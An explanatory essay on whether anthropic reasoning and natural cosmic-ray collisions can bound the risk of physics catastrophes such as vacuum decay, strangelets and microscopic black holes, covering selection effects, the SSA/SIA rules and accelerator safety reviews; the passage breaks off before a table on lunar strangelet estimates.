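# Can anthropic reasoning bound the risk that advanced civilizations destroy themselves through physics?

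## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Anthropic reasoning is the study of how to draw conclusions from evidence that only a living observer could have collected. Philosophers and cosmologists have applied it to the origin of life, the values of the physical constants, and how often a physical event destroys a planet or a whole region of space. Such an event might happen naturally, or a civilization might cause it, for example with a particle accelerator, a machine that makes fast particles collide.

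The simplest answer appeals to Earth's age, about 4.5 billion years. If events that destroy planets were common, one would probably have struck Earth by now, so they must be rare. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied partly on this argument to assess the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. They noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have hit Earth throughout its history at energies above the LHC's, "and the planet still exists".

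Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that survival may show much less than it seems to. A catastrophe that destroys every observer leaves nobody to look back on it, so anyone asking about the risk will see an unbroken history, however common such catastrophes are. In their extreme example, some process sterilizes a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Almost every region would be dead, but the inhabitants of an extremely lucky one would see a past like ours and could take the same false comfort from it.

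### Three feared accidents

Most of the debate concerns three hypothetical accidents. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined all three in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and Ellis's group reexamined them for the LHC. Both groups concluded that the machines were safe.

The first accident is vacuum decay. Physicists regard empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. Our vacuum may be metastable, meaning that it is stable against small disturbances but is not in its lowest-energy state. If some region dropped into a lower-energy state, the change would spread outward at nearly the speed of light and destroy any ordinary matter it reached. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues,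 2025) describes this change as a growing bubble inside which the constants of physics take different values.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of strange quark matter. Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks, while strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists have suggested that strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei. If so, a strangelet might absorb the nuclei it touched and turn them into more strange matter until it had converted the whole planet. To do this it would need a negative charge, because nuclei are positively charged and a positive strangelet would repel them.

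The last fear is a microscopic black hole. In some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes strong at very short distances, and a particle collision could squeeze enough energy together to form one. Ellis and colleagues compare the energy of a proton collision at the LHC to that of two mosquitoes colliding. Physicists expect such a small black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. The danger would come from one that failed to evaporate, sank into the Earth and slowly swallowed it.

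Each of these could start in more than one way, and the cause matters as much as the physics. A natural catastrophe is a destructive event whose rate does not depend on what any civilization does. Tegmark and Bostrom call such events "exogenous", and they include asteroid impacts, nearby supernovae and vacuum decay set off by a cosmic ray. A triggered accident is a catastrophe that technology causes, on purpose or not. Vacuum decay started by an accelerator is a triggered accident, even though the bubble would be identical to one started by a cosmic ray. A limit on the natural rate therefore applies to an accelerator experiment only if the experiment has a natural counterpart, an event in nature that creates the same conditions.

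Triggered accidents also differ in how far they reach. A local accident destroys only the planet or civilization that caused it. Examples are a war fought with engineered microbes and, normally, a stable black hole that consumes its makers' planet. A spreading accident travels outward through space and can reach other civilizations. Vacuum decay is the clearest example. Strangelets and black holes could in principle spread too, because, as Tegmark and Bostrom note, a collapsing planet might eject more of the same particles and cause neighbouring planets to collapse too.

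What we can learn about these accidents depends on how far the destruction spreads. Astronomers could in principle see that a distant planet had collapsed, but they could not see vacuum decay approaching, because the front arrives almost together with the light that would warn of it. If a distant civilization destroys only itself, the accident doesn't affect our history, so we can't estimate how often such accidents happen directly from the length of our history.

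### Rates and survival

The usual model of a catastrophe assumes a constant rate. The catastrophe timescale, written τ (the Greek letter tau), is the average waiting time for a catastrophe in a given region, and the rate is 1/τ. In a short interval Δt the chance of destruction is then Δt/τ. To find the chance of surviving a long time t, cut t into n short pieces and multiply the chances of getting through each one:

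(1 − t/(nτ))ⁿ, which approaches e^(−t/τ) as n grows.

If τ is 1.5 billion years and t is 4.5 billion years, the age of the Earth, the exponent is −3. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, one planet in twenty lasts that long. With τ = 15 billion years, the fraction is 0.74. In the extreme case of one catastrophe every 10,000 years, it is e^(−450,000), a decimal with more than 195,000 zeros after the point. The fraction is still not zero, so in a large enough universe somebody might be living on a planet that has survived that long.

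If the rate of destruction is constant, a planet that has survived 4.5 billion years faces the same risk next year as a new one does. With τ at 1.5 billion years, destruction would be likely over the life of a planet, but the chance of it in the coming century would be about one in 15 million.

### Likelihood and confidence

Learning about τ from evidence requires likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed evidence. Bayesian updating combines this likelihood with the hypothesis's prior probability, which is its probability before the evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives the standard rule that the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood.

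Suppose someone considers only two values of τ, 1.5 and 15 billion years, and starts by thinking them equally probable. If she treats Earth like a machine she has watched from a safe distance, the likelihoods of its survival are 0.05 and 0.74, respectively. Her probability for the shorter timescale then falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.74), or about 6%.

Now suppose she reasons that whoever asks the question must find a surviving planet, whatever τ is. Survival then has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, so the same formula leaves the probability of the shorter timescale at 50%. Philosophers have not settled which treatment is right. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes the same disagreement about the existence of life, which some count as evidence and others take as given before weighing any evidence.

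Physicists often report a limit at a "confidence level" instead of a probability. They exclude a hypothesis at 95% confidence if a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur no more than 5% of the time were the hypothesis true. Under the safe-distance treatment, Earth's age excludes every τ below about 1.5 billion years at this level.

A confidence level takes no account of how plausible a hypothesis was to begin with, so excluding those short timescales at 95% confidence does not mean they have a 5% probability of being true. In the two-value example, the same evidence and the same "95% exclusion" lower the probability of the shorter timescale to 0.7% for a person who started at 10%, but only to 38% for a person who started at 90%. Trained people often read a 95% exclusion as a 5% probability. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*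 (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and teachers of statistics, and found this confusion in every group.

### Evidence about one's own place

An observation selection effect is a limit on what can be observed that comes from the conditions observers need in order to exist. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, introduces the idea with a fishing net, an example he takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. A hundred fish come up, all longer than six inches. This is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish if the net cannot hold them. Observers are a net of this kind for planets. Bostrom imagines a telepathic poll of every intelligent species in the cosmos, asking each whether intelligent life evolved on its planet. All would answer yes, and the pollster would be no wiser about how easily such life evolves.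 A poll on whether each planet had so far escaped destruction would go the same way. (Past catastrophes that are missing from our record because they would have prevented us make up what researchers call the anthropic shadow.)

Bostrom adds that the answers are uninformative only when comparing hypotheses under which someone would exist somewhere to give them. If a hypothesis made observers unlikely to arise anywhere, their existence would be evidence against it.

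Selection effects call for care with self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building. No matter how many facts he learns this way, he does not know that the biography is his or which aisle he is standing in. Our date in cosmic history is also self-locating information. We could read a complete history of the universe, including every civilization in it, and still not know which one was ours.

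There are two competing rules for reasoning from such evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer should reason as if drawn at random from all the actual observers in their reference class, meaning the observers they count themselves among for this purpose. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an observer should take their own existence as favouring each hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in their situation would exist if it were true.

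A small example shows how they differ. A fair coin decides whether a world will contain 10 people or 100. Everyone knows this. Each person has a birth number, starting with 1 for the first person, but doesn't learn it until later. Ana is one of these people, and the reference class is all the people in her world.

Before Ana learns her number, the small world has a probability of 1/2 under SSA, the same as the coin's odds, because she was bound to be a member of whichever population came about. Under SIA, the large world is more likely because it has ten times as many people she might be. The odds of the small world to the large one become 10 to 100, so the small world's probability drops to 1/11.

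Then she learns that she is number 7. The chance of drawing that number is 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large world, so the odds on the small world are multiplied by ten, whichever rule she follows.

| What Ana knows | Small world under SSA | Small world under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she exists | 1/2 (50%) | 1/11 (9%) |
| Her birth number is 7 | 10/11 (91%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Her birth number is 43 | 0 | 0 |

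The last row helps to explain the middle one. A number above 10 would have ruled out the small world, so a number of 10 or less has to count in its favour. This holds under both rules. They differ at the first step, in what they let Ana conclude from existing at all, and their odds stay a factor of ten apart from then on. Both rules lead to conclusions that many philosophers find hard to accept.

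SSA also requires choosing a reference class, and Bostrom shows that the choice can change the answer. In his example, a man is created in room 1 however a coin lands, and if it lands heads, something is also created in room 2. You find that you are the man in room 1. If the second occupant would have been another man, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/3, since on heads you might have been him. If it would have been a rock, the probability is 1/2, because you could not have been a rock. Bostrom lists harder cases, such as a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal, where it is unclear which figure is right.

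### The question stated precisely

People who ask about "the risk" of a catastrophic physics accident may have any of several probabilities in mind:

- the rate of natural catastrophes, 1/τ, for a planet or a region of space;
- the probability that a particular experiment causes an accident;
- the rate at which other civilizations start spreading accidents that could reach us;
- the probability that a civilization like ours ends itself in a local accident.

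The evidence from our own position is that Earth has lasted 4.5 billion years and that it formed rather late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang by the figure Tegmark and Bostrom use. They used this late formation to derive a limit of about one natural catastrophe per billion years.

The question is how much, if at all, our survival and our place in time limit each probability on the list. For each one, we have to work out how the likelihood of those two facts changes as the danger grows, then check whether the resulting limit holds under both SIA and SSA, and for more than one reference class.

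## Define the accident and ask whether technology could cause it

A limit on natural catastrophes covers an experiment only if the experiment has a natural counterpart, so we first have to know what would start the accident. Pairs of fast particles collide in nature all the time, but a thousand may never have arrived at one point at the same time. A usable definition of the accident therefore includes both the damage and the conditions that would cause it: which particles, how many, at what energy and in what arrangement.

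Vacuum decay is the hardest of the feared accidents to define in this way. Physicists do not know whether our vacuum can decay, and they have proposed several triggers, some of which may have no natural counterpart.

### How a vacuum decays

The field that matters most here is the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives many fundamental particles their mass. Physicists draw its potential as a curve showing how much energy a given volume of space holds at each value of the field. Our vacuum sits in a dip in this curve, at a field value of about 246 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) If the curve drops lower at another field value, our vacuum is metastable, and only the hump in between, called the potential barrier, keeps the field where it is.

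In quantum mechanics, the field has a small probability of tunneling through the barrier even without enough energy to climb it. The tunneling happens first in one tiny region, where it forms a bubble of the new vacuum. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on whether an advanced civilization could set off such a decay, compares the process to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. Forming a bubble's surface takes energy, while its interior releases energy. Small bubbles have too much surface for their volume, so they vanish.

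Let σ be the energy of the bubble's wall per unit area, and ε the energy that each unit of volume releases when it changes. A bubble of radius R at rest then has the energy

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

The table gives R in units of σ/ε and energy in units of 4πσ³/(3ε²). In these units, forming the wall takes 3R² of energy and the interior releases R³.

| Radius | Cost of the wall | Energy released inside | Total energy |
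|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 64 | −16 |

The critical radius of a bubble is 2σ/ε. A smaller bubble loses energy by shrinking, so it collapses, while a larger one loses energy by growing, so it keeps growing. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) gives the same critical radius.

A decay can start in two ways. Something can supply 4 units of energy and push a bubble to the top of the barrier. Or the field can tunnel straight to a bubble of radius 3, which needs no outside energy because its interior releases exactly as much energy as its wall requires. *Primordial Black Holes and Higgs Vacuum Decay* (Gregory, 2023) gives the probability of tunnelling as roughly e^(−27π²σ⁴/(2ε³)), in units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1. Doubling σ makes the exponent 16 times as large, which helps explain why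 the predicted lifetimes are so long.

These formulas assume a wall much thinner than the bubble. A Higgs bubble has a thick wall, so physicists calculate its shape numerically, but whether it grows or collapses still depends on the balance between surface and interior energy.

As the bubble grows, the energy it releases drives the wall to nearly the speed of light. Inside, particles become so heavy that gravity overcomes the forces holding them apart and atoms collapse, according to Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024). In 1980 the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation and found that when the new vacuum has negative energy, as the Higgs one would, the inside of the bubble collapses into a singularity. They wrote that one might have hoped the new vacuum would eventually hold "structures capable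 of knowing joy", but that "this possibility has now been eliminated." The collapse does not protect anyone outside, because the wall keeps expanding even if a black hole forms inside the bubble, as Strumia notes.

### Is our vacuum metastable?

At large field values h, the Higgs potential is close to λh⁴/4, where λ is the strength with which the Higgs field acts on itself. The mass of the Higgs boson sets λ at low energy, and the effect of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it as the energy rises. If λ turns negative, the potential falls below its value in our vacuum. Given the best current measurements, this happens somewhere between 10^10 and 10^12 GeV, at least several hundred thousand times the energy of an LHC collision.

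Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, calculated how wrong each measurement would have to be for the vacuum to be stable rather than metastable. The Higgs mass would have to be 24 standard deviations higher, which leaves little room for doubt, but the top quark mass leaves more. With the other values fixed, stability requires a top mass of about 171.1 GeV. Inferring the mass from how often colliders produce top quarks gives 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is 1.9 standard deviations above that value. Fitting simulations to the debris of top-quark decays gives nearly the same mass with a smaller error, 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV, which is 5.1 standard deviations above it. Our confidence in metastability therefore depends heavily on how far we trust the simulations.

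Vacuum stability also depends on the strength of the strong force, which binds quarks together. That strength would have to be 3.7 standard deviations higher than measured to stabilize the vacuum by itself. But if the strength and the top quark's mass are both slightly off, a combined shift of less than two standard deviations is enough, using the more cautious top mass.

More recent work has not settled whether the vacuum is stable. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) places the measurements close to the stability boundary and concludes that stability remains possible. Hiller and colleagues estimate that reducing the uncertainty in the top mass to 0.2 to 0.3 GeV would settle the question if the central value does not change. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, expect a future electron–positron collider to reduce that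 uncertainty to a few hundredths of a GeV.

Even with a perfect measurement, these calculations would still depend on the larger assumption that the Standard Model, the current theory of all known particles and forces except gravity, holds far beyond the energies at which anyone has tested it. An undiscovered particle could make the vacuum stable, or less stable than the calculations suggest.

If the Higgs vacuum is metastable, it should still last far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years. Andreassen, Frost and Schwartz calculated in 2018 that it would survive for about 10^139 years, and for more than 10^58 years with 95% confidence. In *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024), Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues found that earlier calculations had counted some quantum fluctuations too many times. Their correction raised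 the estimated decay rate from 10^−877 to 10^−871 decays per billion years per cubic gigaparsec (a cube about 3.3 billion light-years on each side).

The lifetime from 2018 and the rate from 2024 are different quantities. A distant bubble takes time to arrive, so the volume of space from which one could reach us grows with the cube of the waiting time, and the chance of destruction grows with the fourth power. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the newer rate corresponds to a waiting time of about 10^227 years, far longer than the 2018 lifetime of 10^139 years. The measurement errors are large enough to account for the difference. In Baratella's calculation, changing the top mass by one standard deviation shifts the rate's exponent of −871 by about 200.

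Strumia gives a formula for the volume of our past light cone, which is every place and time from which a light-speed signal could have reached us by now. That volume is about 40 of Baratella's units, so the expected number of natural decays that have already reached us is around 10^−869. Earth's survival is therefore almost exactly as likely if the Higgs vacuum is metastable as if it is stable, and we can't use it to tell which is true.

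### Collisions and fireballs

Starting the decay on purpose would take surprisingly little energy. Strumia writes h_top for the field value at the top of the barrier, about 10^10 GeV. Inside the bubble the field must exceed h_top, and the radius must be at least about 1/(h_top√|λ|), or the field will smooth itself out again. A bubble of this size has an energy of about 4πh_top/√|λ|. A single Higgs boson squeezed into the same space has an energy of about h_top√|λ|. Dividing the first energy by the second gives the number of bosons in the bubble:

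N ≈ 4π/|λ| ≈ 1000.

A numerical solution puts the minimum energy near 500 joules, about what a 50-kilogram person gains by falling one metre. The difficulty is fitting all of it into a region roughly 10^−25 metres wide, as about a thousand Higgs bosons that overlap in one smooth wave.

A collision between two particles could in principle supply the energy, but it would almost never produce that arrangement. The probability that two particles turn into coordinated bosons falls exponentially with the number of bosons, and for a thousand it is about as small as the probability of spontaneous decay. Raising the collision energy makes little difference. For thin-walled bubbles, it can cut the exponent to 16% of its original value at best, and beyond that point the exponent grows again. Strumia's approximate calculations for the thick-walled Higgs bubble show no reduction.

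Some physicists had suggested a way around this, which they called "Higgsplosion". The number of ways to produce N Higgs bosons grows so quickly with N that it might outweigh the drop in probability from each additional boson. Strumia replies that the suggestion uses an approximation in a range where it is unreliable, and that a calculation designed for that range again gives an exponentially small rate.

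Cosmic rays have probably made two-particle collisions of the relevant energy. If they are spread evenly through space, the most energetic collision in our past light cone reached about 10^11 GeV. Strumia argues that many more collisions took place inside the compact objects that accelerate cosmic rays, such as magnetars, which are neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields. Crowding there could raise the number of collisions by a factor of 10^20 or, on very generous assumptions, 10^59. Even then, the total number of collisions is below e^160. If each has around an e^−1000 chance of starting a decay, the expected number of decays is below e^−840, or about 10^−365.

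Collisions between more particles are much rarer. Three cosmic rays may have met at such energies near a magnetar, but each additional particle multiplies the number of collisions by about (E₀/E)⁵, where E₀ is about 10 GeV in the most favourable case. At E = 10^10 GeV, each additional particle makes collisions about 10^45 times rarer. Strumia concludes that a thousand cosmic rays have never collided at this energy.

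A civilization could try to produce enough Higgs bosons by aiming many beams of protons or electrons at one point. The resulting fireball would contain every known kind of particle, and its heat would make the decay less likely. Particles get their mass from the Higgs field, so raising the field among many particles takes extra energy. The probability of decay in a hot gas is roughly e^(−6.015πκ/|λ|), where κ, about 0.35, measures the strength of this effect. If |λ| is 4π/1000, the value that gives a thousand bosons, the exponent is about −530. The temperature does not appear in the formula, so making the fireball hotter would barely raise the probability. *Destroying the universe* argues similarly that a lump of very dense matter would hold the field down.

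### A wave of Higgs bosons

One trigger works in theory. Strumia simulated a spherical wave of about a thousand Higgs bosons, each with an energy near h_top, converging on a single point. A wave that was slightly too weak formed a bubble that briefly crossed the top of the barrier and then dissolved, but with a slightly stronger wave the bubble expanded and the vacuum decayed. About 2,500 bosons, each with a hundredth of that energy, could do the same. The field goes over the barrier instead of tunnelling through it, so the decay doesn't depend on a very improbable tunnelling event.

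Such a wave would be hard to produce because nobody can store Higgs bosons. Even one with an energy of 10^9 GeV travels less than half a micrometre before it decays, so a machine would have to create them all around the target at the same instant. Strumia imagines doing this with many colliders that use muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Strumia estimates that, at best, about one in a hundred million encounters between a muon and an antimuon would produce a suitable Higgs boson, so a thousand bosons would take about 10^11 encounters.

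*Destroying the universe* adds a harder requirement, that each boson be spread over the whole spherical shell, with every part of its wave moving inward in phase. An ordinary collision makes a boson in one place, moving in one direction, which contributes very little to the required wave. Adding more collisions would fill the region with debris and heat. To avoid this, each muon pair would have to start out in an entangled state spread over the same shell, like the desired wave running backwards in time. *Destroying the universe* calls preparing even one such pair "completely fantastical".

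A civilization might have a reason to trigger vacuum decay, since the transition to a lower vacuum would release energy. Strumia considers whether it could hold a bubble of the lower vacuum in place by surrounding it with hot particles. In one example, a bubble no more than 10^−16 metres across releases up to 10^28 joules, but containing it soon takes more energy than it has released. Strumia also considers larger bubbles, in which gravity is strong, as a possible energy source. If containment failed, the bubble would destroy the civilization and everyone else it could reach.

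### Tiny black holes

Bubbles in a fizzy drink form first on scratches in the glass, which supply part of their surface. A small black hole might do the same for a bubble of new vacuum. Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015), in *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum*, calculated that with such a seed the Higgs vacuum could decay within millions of Planck times, far less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. That result applied to thin-walled bubbles under very restrictive conditions, but *The fate of the Higgs vacuum* (Burda, Gregory and Moss, 2016) reached the same conclusion for bubbles of any profile.

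In Gregory's account of this work, the bubble forms around the black hole and leaves a slightly lighter one inside. The exponent that makes the decay unlikely is about MδM/M_p², where M is the mass of the original black hole, δM is the small loss of mass and M_p is the Planck mass, a few millionths of a gram in Gregory's convention. A smaller black hole makes this exponent smaller and vacuum decay faster, but it also evaporates faster, and the decay has to happen before the black hole is gone. Gregory finds that for a black hole of about a gram, vacuum decay can be around ten billion times faster than evaporation.

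Critics object that the method treats the black hole as if it sat in a bath of radiation at its own temperature, whereas a real black hole radiates into much colder space. Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2021), in *Black hole induced false vacuum decay from first principles*, developed a method that distinguishes these two situations. In their simplified model, which had one dimension of space and one of time, a sufficiently hot black hole still triggered decay easily, but they suspected that this was because of the missing dimensions. Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2022) then added the barrier that partly traps radiation near a realistic black hole. With it, decay around a black hole in empty space stayed exponentially rare at every temperature.

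Geller and Telem (2026) offer a physical reason in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*. A hot black hole throws out fast-moving bubble walls that at first seem to have enough energy to clear the barrier, but the fastest walls lose most of their energy almost at once as waves in the surrounding field. The remaining energy is too little to cross the barrier, so the bubble still has to tunnel. Their calculation covers thin-walled bubbles in two simple models, and they do not claim to rule out every other way of producing a bubble.

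A calculation in full three-dimensional space supports the same conclusion. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov, 2026) uses a simple field with a strength g and finds that the probability of decay is about e^(−91/g²) in empty space and e^(−48/g²) around the most effective black hole. If g² is 0.1, the black hole raises the probability by a factor of about 10^187, from 10^−395 to 10^−208, which is still effectively zero. Smaller black holes are hotter, but their radiation thins out with distance before it can fill a bubble of critical size.

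*Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) also finds only a weak effect, but its decay rate returns to the empty-space value for the very smallest black holes, whereas the rate calculated by Gazizov and colleagues stays higher. *False vacuum decay catalyzed by black hole in a heat bath* (Hu, Kamada and Shkerin, 2026) addresses the separate problem of black holes in the hot early universe, but so far only in two dimensions. None of the recent calculations uses the actual Higgs potential. Still, the case for rapid decay assumes an equilibrium that real black holes do not have, and decay stays rare in the calculations that drop this assumption, except in the toy model whose result Shkerin and Sibiryakov distrusted.

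*Destroying the universe* points out that detecting even one small black hole left over from the early universe would count strongly against the idea that tiny black holes trigger vacuum decay. Astronomers have not confirmed any such black hole. An evaporating black hole passes through every smaller mass before it disappears, so if tiny black holes did trigger vacuum decay, one that had evaporated anywhere in our past light cone could have destroyed us.

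### What physicists think

To find out how experts judge these possibilities, Stone and colleagues identified 105 relevant researchers and received 20 replies. Of those who replied, 85% had published on vacuum decay.

The survey first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 45.6%, but few respondents had positive reasons for an answer near that. Seven gave 70% to 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10% or less, and many of them expected unknown physics to make the vacuum stable. The other six chose 50%, often to signal that nobody can know. Most of the disagreement was about whether to trust the Standard Model at extreme energies.

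The second question asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably make the vacuum decay, on purpose or by accident, if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered 0%, five answered between 90% and 100%, one answered 10%, and one answered 50%. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8%, but this does not fit their own counts. The five highest answers alone would make the mean at least 22.5%, and the 10% and 50% answers raise that minimum to 25.5%. The mean is a poor summary in any case, because hardly anyone gave an answer near it.

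Four of the people who answered 0% argued that if anything could trigger a decay, it would have happened already, in the hot early universe or in the billions of years since. Strumia's results support this for fireballs and two-particle collisions, but not for a focused wave of a thousand Higgs bosons, which nature has probably never produced. Three others thought that triggering a decay would take too much energy or that quantum field theory forbids it, and two said that an experiment would act only locally and leave the Higgs vacuum unaffected.

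The five people at the other end argued that a sufficiently advanced civilization can do anything the laws of physics allow. Their suggestions included artificial black holes and a particle accelerator as large as the Sun. This argument is also too hasty, because the laws may allow a state, such as the Higgs wave, without providing a practical way to reach it.

The sample was small, and Stone and colleagues do not present it as representative. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared the media would use the results against current experiments. The same worry might have led some respondents to give lower numbers. Stone and colleagues stress that the answers have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned facilities.

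### An estimate built from parts

*Destroying the universe* gives one person's estimate, with its steps laid out, of the chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. The estimate is about 25%, and it combines the Higgs route with a route through some other, unknown vacuum.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Measurements imply a metastable Higgs vacuum | 90% |
| The Standard Model holds well enough at high energies | 80% |
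| The Higgs vacuum is metastable | 0.9 × 0.8, about 70% |
| If so, a civilization could make the Higgs wave | 10% |
| If so, black holes trigger decay and a civilization could make them | 20% × 30% = 6% |
| Higgs route | 70% × about 15%, or about 10% |
| Our vacuum is metastable in some other way | 80% |
| If so, a civilization could trigger the decay | 20% |
| Other route | 80% × 20% = 16% |
| At least one route works | 1 − (0.90 × 0.84), about 25% |

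The 15% in the Higgs row is the chance that the wave or the black holes would work, assuming the two are independent. The last row also relies on the two routes being independent. That is questionable because a civilization able to produce the extreme collisions needed for one route would be better placed to attempt the other.

The 30% for making black holes seems high given the essay's own description of the task. With existing methods, an accelerator that brought muons to the required energy would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. The target would be so small that collisions would almost never happen, and it is unclear whether any that did would make a suitable black hole.

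More than half of the total comes from the other route, for which nobody has a calculation. The case for other vacua rests on string theory, which predicts a vast number of metastable ones, and on signs that the early universe went through a different vacuum. The essay's 20% for triggering such a decay is only a forced guess. Replacing it with 2% lowers this route to 1.6% and the total to about 11%.

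The essay and the survey differ most on metastability. Counting both routes, the essay gives a probability of about 90% that our vacuum is metastable, twice the survey's mean. If the vacuum is metastable, the essay's figures imply a roughly 26% chance that technology could trigger the decay, close to the minimum implied by the survey's counts. This agreement means little, because the essay's figure combines many uncertain steps, while most of the physicists surveyed were nearly certain one way or the other.

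Better top-quark measurements should test the 90% in the first row, and theorists could settle the dispute over black holes by calculation. According to the essay, there is no similar prospect of improving the estimates for the other vacua, because their physics probably lies at energies that no foreseeable experiment can reach.

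## Compare the experiment with collisions that happen in nature

Even where nobody can calculate the chance of an accident, natural collisions may put a limit on it. Cosmic rays have struck planets, stars and one another for billions of years, often with more energy than any accelerator provides. If even a small fraction of these collisions caused disasters, many disasters would have happened by now.

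### The 3/N rule

Suppose each collision has the same unknown chance p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that N collisions all pass harmlessly is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that a harmless record allows at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. A thousand harmless collisions limit the chance of disaster per collision to about 0.3%. An experiment that makes n collisions of the same kind has a total chance of disaster of at most about 3n/N.

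At the LHC, for example, two proton beams meet head-on, so the full 14,000 GeV is available to make new particles. But a cosmic ray hits a target almost at rest, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. For a cosmic ray of energy E and a target of mass m, the available energy is about √(2mE), in units where the speed of light is 1. A cosmic ray hitting a proton therefore needs an energy of about 10^8 GeV to make 14,000 GeV available.

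Ellis and colleagues give the rate of cosmic rays above that energy as 5 × 10^−14 per second on each square centimetre of Earth. Multiplying by Earth's area and age gives more than 3 × 10^22 impacts. They expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so n is 2 × 10^17, and the limit is

3 × (2 × 10^17)/(3 × 10^22) = 2 × 10^−5,

or one in 50,000. That is not very comforting when the stake is the planet, but it is a ceiling and not an estimate. A perfectly safe machine would get the same figure from the same count.

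Larger targets give lower limits. The Sun has 10,000 times Earth's surface area, which lowers the limit to 2 × 10^−9. Ellis's group also counts the roughly 10^22 stars in the visible universe and concludes that nature has completed the LHC's whole programme about 10^31 times. Applying the rule to that number gives 3 × 10^−31, but only if we would have noticed a single disaster anywhere, and we wouldn't notice the loss of one star in 10^22. If astronomers would notice only when one star in a thousand had disappeared, the limit would be about 10^−12, because each star has hosted about 10^9 LHC programmes. The limit of 3 × 10^−31 therefore applies only to a disaster that would spread far enough to reach us from wherever it started.

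### What has to match

The rule assumes that natural and artificial collisions are equally dangerous, so they have to be alike in every way that could affect the danger.

The relevant measures for this comparison are how much energy goes into a very small volume and how much each colliding quark carries, not the total energy. Jaffe and colleagues remark that if total energy were the right measure, a batter hitting a fastball would be doing a far more dangerous experiment than any accelerator. Earlier accelerators had already exceeded RHIC in energy per quark, but RHIC's collisions involved more particles. When two gold nuclei collide, hundreds of quarks meet at once and create a high energy density over an unusually large volume. Proton collisions are therefore a weak comparison for RHIC, however many there have been.

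The speed of the products also matters for strangelets and black holes, which have to stop inside a body before they can consume it. An accelerator with two equal and opposite beams can leave new particles almost at rest in the laboratory. A cosmic ray that hits a planet produces the same particles moving at nearly the speed of light, and they may fly straight through the planet or break apart on the way. Speed makes no difference to vacuum decay, since a large enough bubble grows wherever it forms.

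If an experiment has no natural counterpart, N is zero. Since (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every p, a clean record doesn't rule out any value of p. The thousand-boson wave that could push the Higgs field over its barrier probably has no natural counterpart, because Strumia finds that even the most energetic collisions have only an exponentially small chance of producing it. Almost certainly none of the 10^31 natural LHC programmes produced such a wave, so they provide no reassurance about it.

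The same problem affects any attempt to turn a limit on natural catastrophes into a limit on experiments. Tegmark and Bostrom use the RHIC report's claim that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so they divide the limit on the natural rate by 1,000. An experiment without a natural counterpart has no such ratio, so this calculation can't be applied to it.

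### Strangelets, the Moon and exploding stars

The assessment of strangelet risk depends heavily on natural collisions that only partly match those in the experiment. Jaffe's group looked at the Moon because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike rock that contains iron. Cosmic rays that hit Earth mostly meet light nuclei in the air. The group estimated the number of collisions between heavy nuclei on the Moon over five billion years and compared it with the 2 × 10^11 gold–gold collisions planned for RHIC over ten years.

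They then had to allow for strangelets that broke up in the lunar soil. For a small strangelet with a charge of −1, one of their more pessimistic models reduced the effective number of lunar collisions by a factor of a million. The table gives their results. "Gold" stands for all the heaviest nuclei, and the lower energy is that of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

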